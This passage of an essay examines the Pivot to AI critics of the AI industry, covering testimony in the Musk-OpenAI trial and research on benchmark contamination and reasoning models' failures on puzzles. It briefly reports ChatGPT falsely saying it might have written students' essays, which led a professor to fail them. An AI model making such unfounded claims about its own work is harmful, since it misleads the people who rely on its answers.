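Murati's testimony fits the theory especially poorly. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, because she feared the company would fall apart. Whatever she thought of Yudkowsky, she wasn't trying to remove Altman for lacking faith. Another former director, Shivon Zilis,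 supported part of Toner's account, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

Safety did come up, but as a reason why oversight and honesty mattered. McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also said that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters. Directors might put up with an evasive chief executive who makes money if they think the company is building an ordinary chatbot,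 but they have more reason to worry if they think it is building AGI. Castor and Gerard are therefore probably right that the directors' beliefs mattered, since those beliefs made Altman's candor more important, but the directors weren't punishing him for not sharing them.

The trial didn't settle whether the accusations were true. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the jurors never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Several witnesses, including Sutskever, had businesses that compete with OpenAI. But when Sutskever testified, he also held about $7 billion of OpenAI stock and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had good reason not to damage the company, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible.

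### Whether venture capital won

Altman returned to OpenAI within days. About 700 of its 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman. On 22 November, Castor and Gerard updated their second post to say that "Venture capital won" and that OpenAI was now "just another startup" that wanted only to grow.

They were largely right about where the company was going. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that it became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. She worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was planning to sell shares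 to the public.

But "Venture capital won" leaves out most of the people who brought Altman back. Investors pushed hard for his return, and Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to quit believable, but nearly the whole company joined in that threat. Sutskever said he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and denied that he was worried about losing his own shares. OpenAI is also not quite like other start-ups, because its nonprofit still owns part of the business, a stake that one of the company's lawyers valued at $200 billion.

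### Belief that pays

Brockman's private journal shows how belief and money can mix. In September 2017, during a struggle with Musk for control of OpenAI, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if it became a for-profit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". Fortune (2026) quotes both passages and reports that the judge quoted from the journal in her order sending the case to trial. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked the journal and that the context told a very different story. By May 2026 Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

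The journal suggests that Brockman wanted to be very rich and worried about misleading Musk, but not that he thought AGI was nonsense. The complaints against Altman don't suggest that he thought so either. They are about what he told colleagues and directors about one another and about the company. If they're true, he is less credible on any subject, including AGI. But he could have misled his board about a safety review and still be convinced that he is building the most important technology in history.

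So simple deceit doesn't explain what OpenAI as a whole says about AGI. People there chanted about AGI at parties and told a room full of executives that destroying the company might serve its mission, which they wouldn't have done if they didn't believe in AGI. Altman's own beliefs are harder to judge, but nothing in the case against him shows that he privately doubts what he says about AGI.

A different version of the marketing argument remains possible even if the leaders are sincere. Suppose a hundred founders hold honest opinions about when AGI will arrive, from next year to never. An investor looking for an enormous return has little reason to fund the ones who say never. The most optimistic get the money, hire people who agree with them and end up speaking for the industry. Each of them may be sincere, but the public hears the opinions that investors chose for their potential returns.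 That would explain how Sutskever could sincerely believe in superintelligence and also raise $2 billion for a new company devoted to it. Sincerity would also be a poor guide to accuracy, because investors would have favored the same people whether they were right or wrong.

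## How Pivot to AI answers capability and benchmark announcements

AI products may be much worse than advertised even if every AI executive is sincere. When a company announces a more capable model, Castor and Gerard usually give one of four replies: the model is only autocomplete, people are doing the work behind the scenes, users are imagining a mind that isn't there, or nobody has checked whether the product works.

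### Autocomplete and ELIZA

The autocomplete argument explains a good deal about the ChatGPT of 2023, including the precedents it made up for lawyers. Castor and Gerard warned people not to treat ChatGPT as a search engine or trust its summaries. They also used the argument to predict what such programs wouldn't be able to do, but it is much weaker for that purpose. A program that can do arithmetic will predict the next line of a worked sum better than one that can't, so learning to predict text can involve learning more than style.

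Companies have also added a stage of reinforcement learning to the training of the "reasoning" models that have come out since 2024. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. "No idea of truth or falsity" was a fair description of plain text prediction, but whether an answer is true now affects the training directly.

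Castor and Gerard say people overrate chatbots because of the ELIZA effect. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was alarmed that brief exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Their best example from 2023 is a Texas A&M professor who asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays. It said it might have, so he gave the students zeros. One student then asked ChatGPT whether it had written the professor's PhD thesis, and it gave the same answer. The university reversed the grades.

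The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but it can't explain a high score on a test that a computer marks.

### People behind the curtain

The September 2023 post describes companies that faked their AI with hidden human labour. Facebook's assistant M passed hard queries to people, who ended up answering over 70 percent of all queries. Kaedim, a start-up that claimed to turn sketches into 3-D models by machine learning, paid human modellers $1 to $4 for each 15-minute job. When the London start-up Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025, a Pivot to AI headline expanded AGI as "A Guy Instead".

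Training real models also takes human labour. Castor and Gerard wrote that commercial AI depends on underpaid workers in English-speaking African countries, who label data and write better answers for companies such as Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI. One Kenyan worker said he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's responses.

Only the faking shows that the software can't do the job. Annotators' pay is a serious complaint about the industry, but a trained model answers without annotators' help.

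### Eight GPT-3s in a trenchcoat

Castor and Gerard argued that the technology was "running out of steam". They said that OpenAI had taken about three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that GPT-4 had turned out to be "eight instances of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat". They cited a blog post and a tweet. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's design, but the rumour was that it used an approach called a mixture of experts.

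A language model is a stack of layers, and in an ordinary one every word fragment passes through the whole of every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks one or two of them for each fragment. The experts learn together as parts of one network and share the rest of it, so they aren't separate chatbots and couldn't write a sentence on their own. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer. Its name suggests 56 billion adjustable numbers, but it has about 47 billion because the experts share parts of the network, and it uses only about 13 billion for any one fragment.

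The design therefore lets a company build a larger model without paying to run all of it for every word. Even if the rumour was right, it was evidence that the engineers were saving money, not that they had reached a limit. Readers also learn nothing from the joke about how well GPT-4 worked, which is what Castor and Gerard say people should ask first.

### Does it work?

They took that rule from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which argued that scholars and officials debate the ethics of AI products without checking that the products do anything useful. The paper started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. It sorted the failures into impossible tasks (such as judging criminality from a face), engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and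 false or exaggerated claims. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. A facial recognition pilot on New York's transport network had a reported error rate of 100 percent, but the programme went ahead.

Raji and colleagues also criticised critics who worry that AI will work too well, arguing that this worry assumes AI works at all. Governments have since taken up the problem of AI that doesn't work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a taxonomy of functionality failures and warns that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

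Castor and Gerard slightly overstated the case when they wrote that AI systems are "often" haphazardly constructed and deceptively promoted, while Raji and colleagues wrote that they "can be". The 283 failures also don't show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues chose only failures, and the collection stops before ChatGPT.

"Always put functionality first", followed by "Test and measure", is still excellent advice. Gerard later applied it to individual products in headlines about an "unusable" AI-made peat map of England ("95% right means 5% horribly wrong") and Google's video generator Veo 3 ("We test Google Veo 3: impressive demo, unusable results"). Following this advice also means accepting good results, as Castor and Gerard did in 2023 when they reported that some programmers found GitHub's Copilot much less work than writing routine code by hand.

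### Cribbing the answers

Companies cite benchmark scores as evidence that their AI works. MyPodcastData lists several Pivot to AI posts that attack these scores, including "LLMs can solve any word problem! As long as they can crib the answer" (July 2024) and "AI benchmarks are self-promoting trash" (February 2025). On 8 June 2025 Gerard released an episode called "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think", with the tagline "Anything outside their training", and listed three papers as sources.

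The cribbing charge is about contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of it. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. A model that had memorised the answers rather than learned the method should do worse on the new versions.

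Most of the 25 models did worse. Google's small Gemma2-9b fell from 87 percent to 79, but OpenAI's GPT-4o went only from 95.0 to 94.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini improved slightly. Contamination may have inflated the small models' scores, but there is little sign of it in GPT-4o's. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't significant under a different statistical test, which other researchers prefer.

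In their other, more damaging experiment, they added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 points, GPT-4o's fell to 63 percent and o1-preview's, the highest, fell to 77 percent.

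Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data. That is plausible, because school problems seldom mention a number the pupil doesn't need. But they didn't test schoolchildren, so their results don't show how many would also have subtracted the kiwis.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Gerard's main source in June 2025 was *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They replaced exam questions with four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

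To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Near the point of collapse, the models also produced less reasoning text, although they had plenty of their allowance left.

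A small chance of error on each move can partly explain a collapse like this. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, with every move independent of the others. It will solve the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 percent of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but larger puzzles take more moves, so it is more likely to make a mistake. This can't fully explain the collapse, because Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks yet went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

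Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His strongest point was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

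Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens (word fragments). At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that the models were cutting long answers short before they reached it. When he asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one, though he ran only a few trials. Such programs are a standard exercise and are probably in the training data, so this test can't rule out copying.

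In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40, and that most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for each side in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that length couldn't be the obstacle, and it still failed at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

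In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, threw out badly formatted answers, and took repeated votes until one move led every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With *p* at 99 percent and a lead of four, the error rate per move is about one in 100 million, low enough to finish all million moves about 99 times in 100. The method worked with small models that had no special reasoning training.

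Meyerson and colleagues had divided up the task themselves, so they showed that models can reliably carry out a long plan, not that they can devise one. Still, the result undermines Gerard's headline. The failures at eight disks were mostly bookkeeping errors, and an inexpensive system of checks fixed them. Unreliable bookkeeping is a problem for anyone who wants to give a model a long job unsupervised, but it doesn't mean the model can't think.

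His third source was Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that the text a reasoning model produces before its answer doesn't reveal its thinking, and that assuming it does leads to bad research. This extends the ELIZA warning to reasoning models, but it is in tension with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues examined that same kind of text to learn how models "think".

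### Leaked tests and open problems

Gerard was right that contamination is common. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though human contestants did better in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the older questions had leaked into the training data.

A clearer case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for models to fix that was long a standard test of programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. This would have lowered scores, so a company's announced score could have been too high or too low.

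The posts described so far all predate 2026, and their argument is much harder to reconcile with that year's results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

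The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Castor and Gerard asked for in 2023. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A client would still have reason to be disappointed with more than half of the projects, so "does it work?" remains a good question, even though agents now succeed far more often than they did in 2025.

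The best test of whether a model is copying answers is a problem that nobody has solved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved it that month and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model could have learned its techniques from published papers, as human mathematicians do, but it couldn't have copied the answer from them or got it from an annotator. The ELIZA effect can't explain the result either, because it doesn't make a false proof true. The model still produces its text one fragment at a time, so "autocomplete" remains a defensible description of how it works, but that is no longer a reason to expect it to fail on problems outside the training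 data.

### "Users don't want it"

In September 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that "End users don't actually want AI-based products." They cited the summer dip in visits to ChatGPT's website and the fact that adding AI chat to Microsoft's Bing had barely changed its user numbers. They were badly wrong, as they were about the technology stalling. More than a billion people now use AI. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) describes a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

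Those hours are the scientists' own estimates, and popularity doesn't prove that a product works. People also enjoyed talking to ELIZA. Castor and Gerard made a better complaint in the same post, that language models were mainly used for spam: fake news sites, junk books on Amazon's Kindle store, and so many machine-written stories that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close submissions. The number of people using AI doesn't answer that complaint, because it includes the spammers.
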